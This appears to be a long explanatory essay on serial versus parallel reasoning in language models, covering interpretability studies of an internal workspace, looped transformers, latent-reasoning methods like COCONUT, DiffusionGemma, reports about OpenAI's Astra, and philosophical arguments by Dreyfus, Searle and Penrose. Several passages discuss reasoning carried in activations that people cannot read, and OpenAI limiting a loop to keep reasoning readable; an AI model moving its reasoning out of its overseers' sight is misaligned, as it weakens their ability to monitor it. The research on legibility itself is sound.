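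Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, assessed the study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses. He considers the arithmetic result strong evidence of sequential computation across layers, but cautions that the study shows only a sample of the layers, so the steps may overlap more than the graph suggests.

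The researchers also changed the intermediate steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, it answered 6. Across 50 such questions with a hidden intermediate step, the swap produced the corresponding new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

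A parallel explanation is possible here. For "the capital of the country that makes champagne", a model might work out side by side that the answer has to do with France and that it should be a capital, then add the two patterns to get Paris, rather than going from champagne to France and then to Paris. If so, swapping France for another country and swapping Paris for another city should work equally well at the same layers. But Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer. Nanda therefore thinks the parallel explanation is unlikely in general. When he repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, though, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective for some questions, so a few answers may be computed in parallel.

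### What stays outside the workspace

Much of what a model does needs no workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "Bonjour" when asked how to say "hello" in the language of the passage, but it kept writing fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The network still contained the information about the language, and the part that continues a text didn't rely on the J-space to get it.

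The contrast was even clearer when the model counted characters. To break lines at a regular width, a model has to track each line's length. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the J-space numbers didn't affect where it broke the line. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the answer to 65.

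The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position over a range of layers. With the widest range, the model got almost none of the questions with a hidden step right, but it still did well on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this difference to the model no longer having to keep results in the J-space once it has written them down.

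The J-space doesn't hold much at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read so far appeared in the lens at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. With a list of 80 animals, almost all the animal words appeared after the model had read only a few entries, but this is probably because the J-space held the single idea "animals". When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

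This looks like the narrow process that the theory predicts. Its steps also happen in order, at least for arithmetic and questions with a hidden step. But comparing it to a single stream of thought goes too far, because every position in the text has its own limited J-space, and the network processes all the positions in a prompt at once.

The model can do more than one thing even at a single position. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. Halfway through the word "crookedly", "nine" and then "seven" appeared at successive layers, and the model still copied the word correctly. It could also hold two concepts at once. It had more trouble solving a multi-step problem while holding another concept, which suggests that the two compete somewhat for space.

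Dehaene and Naccache make a similar comparison between the model and the brain. They agree that successive layers carry out serial computations, and suggest that depth in the network could play the role that time plays in the brain. The main difference they see is that loops of nerve cells keep a thought active in the human workspace, whereas activations go through a standard transformer's layers only once in each forward pass.

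Dehaene and Naccache also point out that information enters the human workspace suddenly, all or nothing, which they call ignition. After their first draft, the Anthropic team added an experiment that gave the model a mixture of two country names. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, they represented one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache regard this shift as a sign of limited capacity but still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated in the model.

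### Beyond the studied cases

The examples so far come mostly from short questions whose steps the researchers knew in advance. Knowing the steps lets researchers check a prediction, but choosing such questions favours problems that divide neatly into steps. Nobody has traced a proof or a long program through a large model in the same detail.

Even on suitable questions, the explanations often cover only part of what happens. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, and asked sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Models may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may use the wrong direction for them. The lens has one direction for each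 token, so it can miss concepts that need several tokens. Its output is also mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network.

Independent checks are encouraging but few. Nanda reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company, and is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. He is less sure of the more detailed claims about its structure, some of which may not hold for other models. The commentators from Eleos AI and Rethink Priorities, two research organisations, also think the case for a global workspace isn't conclusive.

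The evidence for parallel work is broader than the evidence for long chains. Researchers found parallel pathways in models adding numbers, answering the Dallas question and finding opposites, and the experiments with rearranged layers suggest that many middle layers do loosely ordered work. The serial chains found inside a single forward pass are short. The longest calculation described here has three operations, and Nanda gives two- or three-step arithmetic as an example of what leading models can do without writing anything down.

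These steps are much larger than the operations counted in serial depth, since a step such as getting from Texas to Austin may take several layers, each containing a long chain of operations. Nanda considers the number of sequential steps a major bottleneck for current models and a reason for them to write down intermediate results, especially on the hardest tasks.

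## Can a model reason without writing its steps in order?

A language model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down, and some models don't write their text from left to right. Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing each token. Other models pass activations from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next, either alongside the written token or in place of it. Text diffusion models draft a whole passage and then revise it. All of these models still compute in a chain of steps that depend on earlier ones, but the designs change how long the chain is, how much of it people can read, or the order in which the words appear.

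### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped transformer called Huginn with 3.5 billion weights. It has only eight different layers, and it produces a token like this:

1. Two opening layers turn the text into activations, e.
2. The software fills a second set of activations, s₀, with random numbers.
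3. A block of four layers combines e with s₀ to produce s₁. The same block then combines e with s₁ to produce s₂, and so on for r rounds.
4. Two closing layers turn the result of the last round into scores for the next token.

The activations pass through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which makes 132 layers for 32 rounds.

The procedure resembles a common way of finding a square root. To find the square root of 10, one takes a guess, divides 10 by it, averages the result with the guess, and repeats the process with that average as the new guess. Starting from 1, this gives 5.5, then 3.66, 3.20 and 3.16, which is correct to two decimal places. Any other positive starting guess leads to the same answer. Every round uses 10 again, as every round in Huginn uses e, and no round can start before the previous one has finished.

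Each extra round of looping adds four layers to the chain of serial steps, just as four more ordinary layers would. Looping doesn't change the order of the text.

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of rounds at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. In an earlier attempt, the model learned to ignore the state s, and it predicted text as well with one round as with 32. A trained model may therefore not use the longer chain of steps that a loop allows.

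The final version did use it. The table gives percentages of correct answers, including those of a twin that the researchers trained in the same way but without the loop:

| Model | Training tokens | Rounds | School maths | Science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without the loop | 180 billion | none | 1.8 | 73.2 |
| Huginn | 180 billion | 32 | 9.0 | 80.6 |
| Huginn | 800 billion | 1 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
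| Huginn | 800 billion | 32 | 34.8 | 93.5 |

More lenient marking raises the maths score in the bottom row to 42.1%. The model also wrote out its steps on these problems, so the scores reflect both written and unwritten reasoning.

On a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, Huginn came close to its best score after eight rounds, while its maths and programming scores improved with more. The researchers also let the model stop when two successive rounds gave nearly the same predictions. It then used 3.5 more rounds per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths, though one might expect maths to need more.

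Looping seems to help more with using information than with storing it. On a set of science questions, Huginn got 38.2% right on its own and 49.2% when the prompt included a relevant fact. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes a 2025 experiment that tested the two abilities separately. Extra loops barely changed the amount of memorised information but improved performance on multi-step maths problems.

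*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra round is a full pass through the repeated block, so the delay before each token grows with the number of rounds. The usual software also stores separate key-value cache entries for every round. But the loop adds no text, while a chain of thought makes the text longer with every step. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) uses this difference to sort such methods.

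Recent models loop much less than Huginn. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layers in a row. Its developers found that a third pass helped too little to justify the extra computation. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 in a row.

### Passing on activations instead of words

Writing a token discards most of what the model has just computed. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each token passes on at most 16 bits. At 16 bits each, the 5,280 activations at a single position hold 5,280 times as much, although many of those bits may be useless to later steps.

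*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced COCONUT, a method that lets a model reason without writing a token at each step. The list of activations at the end of one forward pass becomes the input to the next. After a fixed number of these steps, the model returns to writing and gives its answer. Much of the later work on latent reasoning, in which a model carries a problem from step to step in its activations, grew out of this method.

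The researchers started with GPT-2, a small older model, and trained it on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with activations fed back into the model, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. Without this gradual replacement, the model did no better than one trained to answer directly. The training is also slow, because each list of fed-back activations depends on the previous pass. With six lists, training on one example takes seven passes in sequence, which loses some of the parallelism that made transformers attractive.

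Hao and colleagues tested the method on school maths and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they made up. The table gives percentages of correct answers:

| What the model does before answering | School maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Writes out its steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Feeds activations back (COCONUT) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Reads blank "pause" tokens, after the same gradual training | 24.1 | 96.6 |
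| Nothing | 16.5 | 76.7 |

The third row, which uses blank tokens, is a control. Because the blanks are known in advance, the model can process all of them in one forward pass. They give the model more room for parallel work, but no result travels from the end of one pass to the start of another. On the logic puzzles, the blanks worked almost as well as COCONUT, so COCONUT's large advantage over written reasoning there can't come mainly from the fed-back activations. Hao and colleagues suggest that the amount of computation may not have been the bottleneck on these puzzles. On the maths problems, feeding activations back scored ten percentage points higher than using blanks.

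COCONUT takes more steps than a model that answers directly, but fewer than one that writes out its reasoning. On the maths problems, it took about eight passes, including the answer, compared with 25 for written reasoning. The passes still run in sequence, and the model still writes its answer from left to right, but nobody can read the intermediate results directly.

### Several lines at once?

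Hao and colleagues made the stronger claim that COCONUT can follow several lines of reasoning at once. Geiping and colleagues hoped looped models could do something similar but didn't test it.

The logic puzzles use invented categories and statements such as "every lempus is a rorpus", and the model has to find a path from one name to another. Suppose a character called Alex belongs to four categories, each of which leads to three more. That makes twelve two-link paths, and following them one at a time could take 24 steps. A breadth-first search instead extends every path by one link in each round, so it covers all twelve in two rounds. The search works in parallel within each round, but it still needs one round per link.

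To see what COCONUT was doing in its latent steps, the researchers made it switch to words after one or two of them. In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories. After the first step, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", a kind of "grimpus", which was another of the four categories, so the first step hadn't committed the model to "lempus". Across all the puzzles, the probabilities were usually spread over several candidates after the first step and more concentrated after the second.

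This shows that the model gave weight to several options, but a search also involves working out where each one leads. Any language model that is unsure of the next word spreads its probabilities over several words, even if it never does that. A model with pause tokens instead of fed-back activations solved almost as many puzzles, which is also evidence against the idea that the search takes place in those activations. The model with pause tokens may have searched in parallel within its layers.

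*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes a further problem with COCONUT, which, when allowed fewer latent steps than it had trained with, tended to jump to the final answer instead of writing the remaining steps. The researchers changed the mixture of examples in each stage of training, and the new version wrote the remaining steps correctly and was much more accurate. Since the evidence for breadth-first search came from interrupting the model in this way, it's safer to repeat the test on the improved version, as the researchers set out to do.

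Evidence against parallel exploration comes from models that receive mixtures of tokens. If a model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, the software can combine the numbers that represent the two words in those proportions and use the result, called a soft token, as the next input. A model that explored both possibilities would make later predictions that reflect both. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that models mostly continued as if they had received only the likeliest token. The next mixture then contains mainly continuations of "left", so the "right" possibility soon disappears. Adding randomness to the mixtures reduced the problem.

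The two findings don't directly contradict each other. COCONUT was trained to use its activations, which are not mixtures of known tokens, while the models that Wu and colleagues examined had presumably learned from one definite token at a time. Later theoretical work cited by Hao and colleagues shows that fed-back activations can in principle hold several search paths. But Wu and colleagues found that giving a model information about several options isn't enough to make it pursue them. The evidence from COCONUT comes mainly from small models and artificial puzzles, so it doesn't establish that latent reasoning in general explores many lines at once.

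### Keeping the word as well

A model can also pass both the token and the activations to the next step. In an ordinary transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through the chosen token. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026), a small trained component blends the top layer's activations with the new token at each step, and the blend becomes the next input. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends this by also making the outputs of individual parts of each layer available to the next pass.

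The full-bandwidth model writes its text in the usual order. Its longest chain of steps is about as long as an ordinary model's, since an ordinary model also runs one pass after another. The main difference is that each pass can transfer more information to the next without writing it down, so calculations can continue over many passes while the text shows only part of them.

Models of this kind with one billion weights did about as well as standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. To keep most of the training parallel, the researchers added the feedback only late in training. The models processed a text in parallel, then processed it again with the activations from the first pass as extra input. Only a small share of the training used more than two passes.

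A model might write less if its activations carry more of the reasoning. Raschka reports that the full-bandwidth model wrote shorter solutions to competition maths problems without losing accuracy, but that the difference disappeared after training to follow instructions.

Huginn can do something similar without extra training. Geiping and colleagues started the rounds for each new token from the previous token's final activations instead of random numbers. On average, the model then needed one or two fewer rounds to settle on a prediction.

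### Writing a whole passage at once

DiffusionGemma, a Google model released in 2026, writes in a different order. It uses the same basic transformer as Gemma 4, an ordinary language model with 26 billion weights. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe how it writes a passage of 256 tokens:

1. The model processes the prompt once, and the software fills the 256 positions with random tokens.
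2. In one forward pass, the model calculates probabilities for every position. Each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones.
3. The software picks a token for each position. It keeps the tokens that the model is confident about and replaces the others with new random ones.
4. It also passes on a mixture of likely tokens for each position, much like the soft tokens that Wu and colleagues studied.
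5. The model repeats this until its predictions are confident and stop changing, which usually takes 12 to 16 rounds and never more than 48.

For a longer answer, the software adds the finished passage to the prompt and starts another.

An ordinary model needs 256 sequential passes for the same passage, so DiffusionGemma's chain of passes is usually 16 to 21 times shorter. But much of that chain takes place before there is a finished text. By Engels and colleagues' upper bounds, its longest chain without a readable step is 28.6 times as long as Gemma 4's if people can't interpret the drafts, and 1.1 times as long if they can.

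Several examples show the model working out of order. When the researchers asked it for two sentences about photosynthesis, it predicted with near certainty after one round that the answer would end by the 55th token, although it hadn't yet settled on the words. The finished answer had 50 tokens. When it wrote code, it often settled the main logic before filling in variables and comments that came earlier in the text.

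In another test, DiffusionGemma had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving the answer before the reasons. After four rounds its answer was 9. Over the next three rounds it worked out the square roots later in the text and changed the answer to 8, which is correct because the squares are those of 21 to 28. If 400 itself counted, 9 would be right. An ordinary model couldn't have gone back to change the answer it had already written. DiffusionGemma doesn't always correct its answer either, because early guesses sometimes become fixed before the reasoning is complete.

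The finished text can also omit an intermediate result that later steps depended on. The researchers asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, but with the word "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers and then replaced it with "Gold".

This freedom doesn't remove dependencies between steps. In a Collatz sequence, each even number is followed by half its value, and each odd number by three times its value plus one, so 7 leads to 22, 11, 34 and 17. When DiffusionGemma filled in such a sequence, it couldn't predict more than one number ahead, so it worked in the order of the dependencies, as any other model would.

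DiffusionGemma also provides some evidence about parallel exploration. Before it chose 9 in the question about squares, it gave roughly equal weight to two versions of the text, one with a two-digit answer and one with a one-digit answer. Every later word was one position further along in the first version. But the versions differed mainly in spacing, and Engels and colleagues haven't shown that the model also keeps alternatives with different meanings.

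The researchers also limited the mixtures that the software passes from round to round. Keeping only the eight likeliest tokens for each position left the test scores unchanged, but stricter limits tended to lower them. The model therefore seems to make some use of tokens other than the likeliest, perhaps because it has a component for handling mixtures. Most of the tokens with a probability above 3% were guesses at the final word for that position or a nearby one, which suggests that the model was drafting more than searching through different arguments.

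### Can more rounds solve serial problems?

Liu and colleagues' theorem about diffusion models implies that extra rounds don't help with long chains of reasoning. If the network is limited to TC⁰, every problem the whole model solves with high probability is also in TC⁰, however many rounds it runs.

The proof starts with a limit on how far the model's answers can be from the correct distribution after T rounds. The error is at most

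c × (d (log T)³ / T + ε √(log T)),

where c is a constant, d measures how varied the acceptable solutions are, and ε is the network's average error in removing noise. The first term shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The second grows very slowly and stays small if ε is small enough.

Suppose d and ε stay below fixed limits however long the problem gets, and these limits are low enough for 100 rounds to give the right answer more than half the time. The same 100 rounds then work for every length. If the network has 30 layers, that makes a fixed total of 3,000 layers. Running many copies in parallel with different random numbers and taking a majority vote removes the remaining errors and adds at most a fixed number of layers. The proof shows that suitable random numbers exist for each input length, but finding them might take an enormous amount of time.

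The theorem relies heavily on the assumption of a small error. If a problem has only one right answer, a perfect noise remover would point towards that answer even from an almost random draft, so it would have to find the answer in a single pass, and later rounds could only make it clearer. A model that needs many rounds to work out the answer would point in the wrong direction at first, so its error might be too large for the theorem to apply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that a network used for something other than removing noise could in principle carry out any computation over many rounds.

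The theorem also assumes that noise is added to numbers in normally distributed random amounts, as in image generators. Most text diffusion models don't work this way. DiffusionGemma replaces whole tokens, and LLaDA, a text diffusion model from 2025, fills in blank positions. Another difficulty is that d may grow with the length of an explanation, because a longer explanation can have many more acceptable wordings.

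A simpler argument gives the same result for a single passage from DiffusionGemma. The model runs at most 48 rounds through a fixed number of layers, so the computation has a fixed maximum depth, whatever kind of noise the model uses. Neither argument applies to a long answer. The model writes it one passage at a time, reading the earlier passages, so the number of passes through the layers grows with the text, as it does with a chain of thought. A text diffusion model could also, in principle, use one round per token and write its steps from left to right.

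Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which extra rounds helped little. One text diffusion model predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. This fits the theorem, but it's weak evidence about problems that require a long chain of reasoning, because predicting ordinary text rarely requires one.

### The reports about Astra

Looped transformers became news on 1 September 2026, when the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Looping could let the model write down less of its reasoning.

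OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which neither confirmed nor denied a loop. When Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to this statement. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, treats the loop as a fact. He reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the loop's use to keep the model's reasoning readable, and that Pachocki promised more details of the design later.

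Raschka thinks a loop is very likely but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with a larger number of ordinary layers. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, to use a made-up number, Astra could have 200 different layers, 100 that run twice, or 50 that run four times. The activations would pass through 200 layers in every case. Pachocki also doesn't specify there how OpenAI counts depth, and the two figures for Gemma 3 showed that different ways of counting can give different results for the same model.

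The number of rounds isn't necessarily fixed either. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn with 64 rounds, twice the average in training, and a version with averaged weights scored 38.6% on the maths problems. If Astra does have a loop, a figure for its depth describes the number of rounds OpenAI uses now, and OpenAI might use more later.

For a model with a given set of layers, looping uses more computing power for each prompt, because every extra round adds work. Kahn describes looping as a way to use less, and it can save computation if it lets a smaller model match a larger one. Raschka cites *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that estimated savings of 6.8 to 18% in training computation for the same quality of prediction.

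A looped model may write fewer steps, but this doesn't make its reasoning less sequential. Suppose an ordinary model with 32 layers writes 100 tokens, running 3,200 layers in sequence. A looped model that runs its 32 layers four times per token and writes only 50 tokens runs 6,400, twice as many. It would have to write fewer than 25 tokens to run fewer layers in sequence than the ordinary model.

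The length of Astra's answers doesn't show whether it has a loop. Raschka notes that Astra writes fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same accuracy. But Sol also writes far fewer than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, so more capable models may simply make fewer mistakes to correct in writing.

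## Does being a program on digital hardware limit what a system can do?

Digital hardware limits how fast a system runs and how much it can store, but nobody has shown that it rules out any intellectual task that people can do. The best-known arguments for a deeper limit make different claims. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that computers would fail at certain tasks. John Searle thought a computer could pass every test and still understand nothing. Supporters of integrated information theory deny that a conventional digital computer could be conscious in any significant way, however capable it became.

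### Three descriptions of one sum

These claims are easier to compare if we separate what a system does, how it does it and what it is made of. The neuroscientist David Marr described these three levels in his book *Vision* (1982): the task, the algorithm and the physical implementation. One of his examples was a cash register. If a register and a child both add from right to left and carry the 1, they use the same algorithm, even though the register uses circuits and the child uses nerve cells.

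The levels look like this for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose two pathways Lindsey and colleagues traced:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Task | Find the sum of 36 and 59 |
| Algorithm | Estimate a total near 92, find the last digit separately, then combine the two |
| Physical implementation | Circuits on a chip multiply and add numbers |

A language model needs more than three levels of description. The pathways run on a network of units, the network runs as a series of kernels, and each kernel has its own algorithm for multiplying matrices. The task is also open to interpretation, because the user wants a sum but much of the training rewarded the model for predicting text. To find out which algorithm a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and check the effect on the output, as in tests of causal abstraction.

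A fact about one level of a system may not hold at another. The chip follows its instructions exactly, but the model running on it doesn't add numbers by following the rules that children learn. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, the AI pioneer Seymour Papert accused both sides of the neural network debate of ignoring such differences. He wrote that an account of how life began gives no information about how a tiger looks.

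### Slow brains and fast computers

The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early explanation of why brains should be parallel and computers serial. In *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958 after his death, he compared nerve cells with the vacuum tubes and transistors of his time. A nerve cell took about 15 milliseconds to respond and recover, and the artificial parts were 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast. But they also needed 100 million to a billion times as much space and energy, so nerve cells could perform roughly 10,000 times as many operations a second for the same volume or power.

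Von Neumann concluded that an efficient brain would use its many slow parts at the same time, while an efficient computer would use fewer, faster parts and work mostly one step at a time. This conclusion depended on how small engineers could make the computer's parts. Engineers now fit billions of transistors on a chip, and GPUs use them in parallel. Von Neumann also warned that parallel and serial work aren't always interchangeable, since some operations need the results of others.

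In their foreword to a later edition of von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain*, the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland called the brain "a massively parallel analog machine". *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) notes that this shifts the emphasis from von Neumann's own account, which found the nervous system digital at first sight because a nerve cell either sends a pulse or doesn't. Being parallel or partly analog doesn't stop the brain from computing. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Neural Networks* (1992), the neuroscientist Christof Koch argues that the brain computes in a broad sense, because it represents the world and transforms those representations.

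Connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks, wanted to build on the brain's parallelism. An earlier attempt had stalled. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections couldn't, at any reasonable size, tell whether a number of dots was odd or even. Networks with more layers can solve this problem, so the proof concerned depth rather than parallel computation in general. Interest returned in the 1980s. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus report in Daedalus that the connectionist book *Parallel Distributed Processing* sold 6,000 copies on its first day.

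Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued for the parallel approach in 1982. People can recognise a picture in about half a second, and a nerve cell needs a few milliseconds for each step, so the longest chain of steps (the serial depth) can't be much more than a hundred. An ordinary serial program would need far more steps, so the brain must do much of the work in parallel. A nerve cell combines thousands of inputs in one step, so a hundred such steps are more like a hundred layers of units than a hundred single multiplications.

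### Rules that no unit follows

A parallel network can behave as if it were applying rules one after another. Suppose a network has to choose the sound of the letter c. The letter itself adds 1 to the score for "k", a following e adds 3 to the score for "s", and the ending "ello" adds 5 to the score for "ch". The network picks the highest total:

| Word | k | s | ch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
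| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | k |
| cent | 1 | 3 | 0 | s |
| cello | 1 | 3 | 5 | ch |
| cent, with a smudged e that counts a quarter | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | k |

The network adds all the contributions together. An observer might describe this as checking for the exception "cello", then checking for an e, and otherwise outputting "k", but the network doesn't make these checks in order, and it breaks the rule when a letter is smudged.

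In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky proposed that much of human thought comes from a network that satisfies many soft numerical constraints in parallel. At a higher level, in his account, the result can look like a sequence of rules, although actual behaviour will usually deviate from them somewhat.

Fodor and Pylyshyn published the best-known reply, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, in the same year. They argued that thought has a structure that connectionist models don't explain. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. This is easy to explain if the mind combines symbols for "dog", "cat" and "chased", since "dog" and "cat" can swap places. But a network with one unit for each whole thought could have the first thought without the second.

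Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain might be a connectionist network at the level of nerve cells, and that such a network could implement a system of symbols. But they thought this left open whether the mind was also a network at the level where its states represent the world. Their view also allowed a symbol system to work in parallel. It could do both additions in (3 + 4) × (5 + 6) at once, for example. On their account, parallelism may concern only the implementation, and their disagreement with connectionists is about symbols.

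Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that connectionists had already built networks with structured representations. Researchers could often replace one concept in a language model's activations with another, as one would replace a symbol, but many swaps failed to change the answer as expected. These mixed results are closer to Smolensky's imperfect rules than to symbols that always combine cleanly.

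The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1993) suggested in *Précis of Consciousness Explained* that the brain can be parallel at one level and serial at another. In his account, many specialist circuits work in parallel on tasks such as recognising faces or grasping objects. Groups of these circuits take control in quick succession, which produces a serial "virtual machine", a machine that exists only as a pattern of activity on another one. Its serial character develops partly through habits and culture, including language, and isn't hard-wired.

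A language model that writes out its reasoning also runs a serial process on parallel machinery. In its case, programmers build the loop that feeds each token back into the model, though the model has to learn to use that loop for reasoning. In both cases, one can't infer the order of the reasoning from the order of the underlying operations. Edge, a website about science and ideas, names Searle and Fodor among the philosophers who rejected Dennett's view because they thought the most important aspects of consciousness could never be computed.

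### Dreyfus and the trouble with rules

Hubert Dreyfus's argument is mainly about behaviour. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that programs built from explicit rules would fail at tasks that need common sense. A programmer might write the rule that a dropped glass breaks. But the glass might be plastic, it might land on a carpet, or someone might catch it. Each exception needs another rule, and the program also needs a way to select the rules that matter in a given situation. If people handle this through skill rather than rules, there may be no complete set of rules to write down.

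In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote in Daedalus that the problem of common sense had blocked progress in theoretical AI for a decade. They suggested that a child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn to recognise typical cases without ever forming a theory. Their criticism of rule-based AI has held up well, since today's language models get most of their knowledge from examples.

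The Dreyfuses' original argument applied to rule-based algorithms, not to the digital hardware that ran them. A chip that runs a neural network follows rules for multiplying numbers, but nobody has to give it rules about glasses. The Dreyfuses recognised this difference. They treated neural networks as a serious alternative to rule-based AI, and noted that a researcher could build one as a physical device or simulate it on a digital computer.

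The Dreyfuses still doubted that networks would achieve much, and wrote that the approach might simply be "getting a deserved chance to fail". One reason was that any set of examples can be continued in more than one way. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could lead to 16 if each number doubles, or to 14 if the gaps grow by two. People usually agree on which continuation is sensible, but a network might not choose the same one. The Dreyfuses thought it might need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to share people's sense of what is appropriate.

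Language models have weakened this objection, because they have no bodies but learn from an enormous record of what people found relevant. They still sometimes fail to generalise, such as to longer versions of tasks that involve tracking changes to a variable. A body may also matter more for physical skills than for tasks on a screen. But these are reasons to expect particular failures, which experiments can check. Needing a body also wouldn't rule out digital hardware, because a robot can run on digital chips.

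### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued that running a program can't by itself be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes back other characters, which the people outside read as perfect answers. He does everything a computer does when it runs the same program, yet he understands no Chinese.

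Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, like a processor, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, so that he would be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics can say that his brain would be running a second system whose understanding he doesn't share, but this is as hard to prove as to disprove.

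If Searle's Chinese room argument works at all, it applies whether a machine runs in series or in parallel. The man in the room works in series, but in 1990 Searle replaced the room with a gym full of people who each do the work of one unit in a neural network. None of them understands Chinese either. Searle also pointed out that a serial machine can carry out any parallel computation.

The Churchlands objected that the Chinese room example rests on an unreliable intuition. They compared it to the reasoning of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. A moving magnet does make such waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. The scale of the Chinese room is misleading in a similar way. A person doing one operation a second would need about 500 years to produce a single token from Llama 3 8B.

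Searle also compared computer models of the mind to a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. But some simulations produce the real thing. A simulated calculator gives correct sums, and a simulated chess player can beat a human opponent. Searle may be right about understanding if it resembles wetness, but a model's proofs and plans would still work. He assumes from the start that the computer's answers are perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect a computer to fail at any task.

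### Penrose on mathematical insight

The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can. This is a claim about behaviour, though he also connected it with understanding and consciousness. His argument develops the work of Kurt Gödel and Turing, and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he presents a version like this:

1. Number all the computations that take a single number as input. Some eventually stop, and others run forever.
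2. Suppose a program A takes two numbers, k and n, and tries to show that computation k never stops on input n. A stops only when it has succeeded, and it never makes a mistake.
3. Use the same number for both inputs. A then depends on a single number, so it must itself be one of the computations in the list. Call its number k.
4. Run A on k and k. This is the same as running computation k on k.
5. If A stopped, it would have shown correctly that this computation never stops. That is a contradiction, so A runs forever.

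Anyone who knows that A makes no mistakes can follow these steps and learn that the computation never stops, but A can't establish this. Penrose concluded that no program captures all of mathematicians' mathematical insight if they could know that the program is sound. He then argued that human insight isn't a computation at all.

This would limit every digital computer, serial or parallel. The usual argument from universality would also fail, because a universal machine can reproduce only computable processes.

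The weakest step concerns whether mathematicians can know that their own reasoning is sound. The result in step 5 follows only if A never makes a mistake. A program that described all of a mathematician's reasoning would be vast, and the mathematician might have no way to check that it was sound. It might also be unsound, since mathematicians make mistakes. Turing had already argued in 1947 that such theorems set no limit on the intelligence of machines that are allowed to be wrong.

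Penrose also needed a physical process that no computer could imitate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff looked for one in quantum effects inside tiny protein tubes in nerve cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that these quantum states would break down far too quickly to affect thought. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed the calculation, but nobody has shown that the brain solves any problem in this way.

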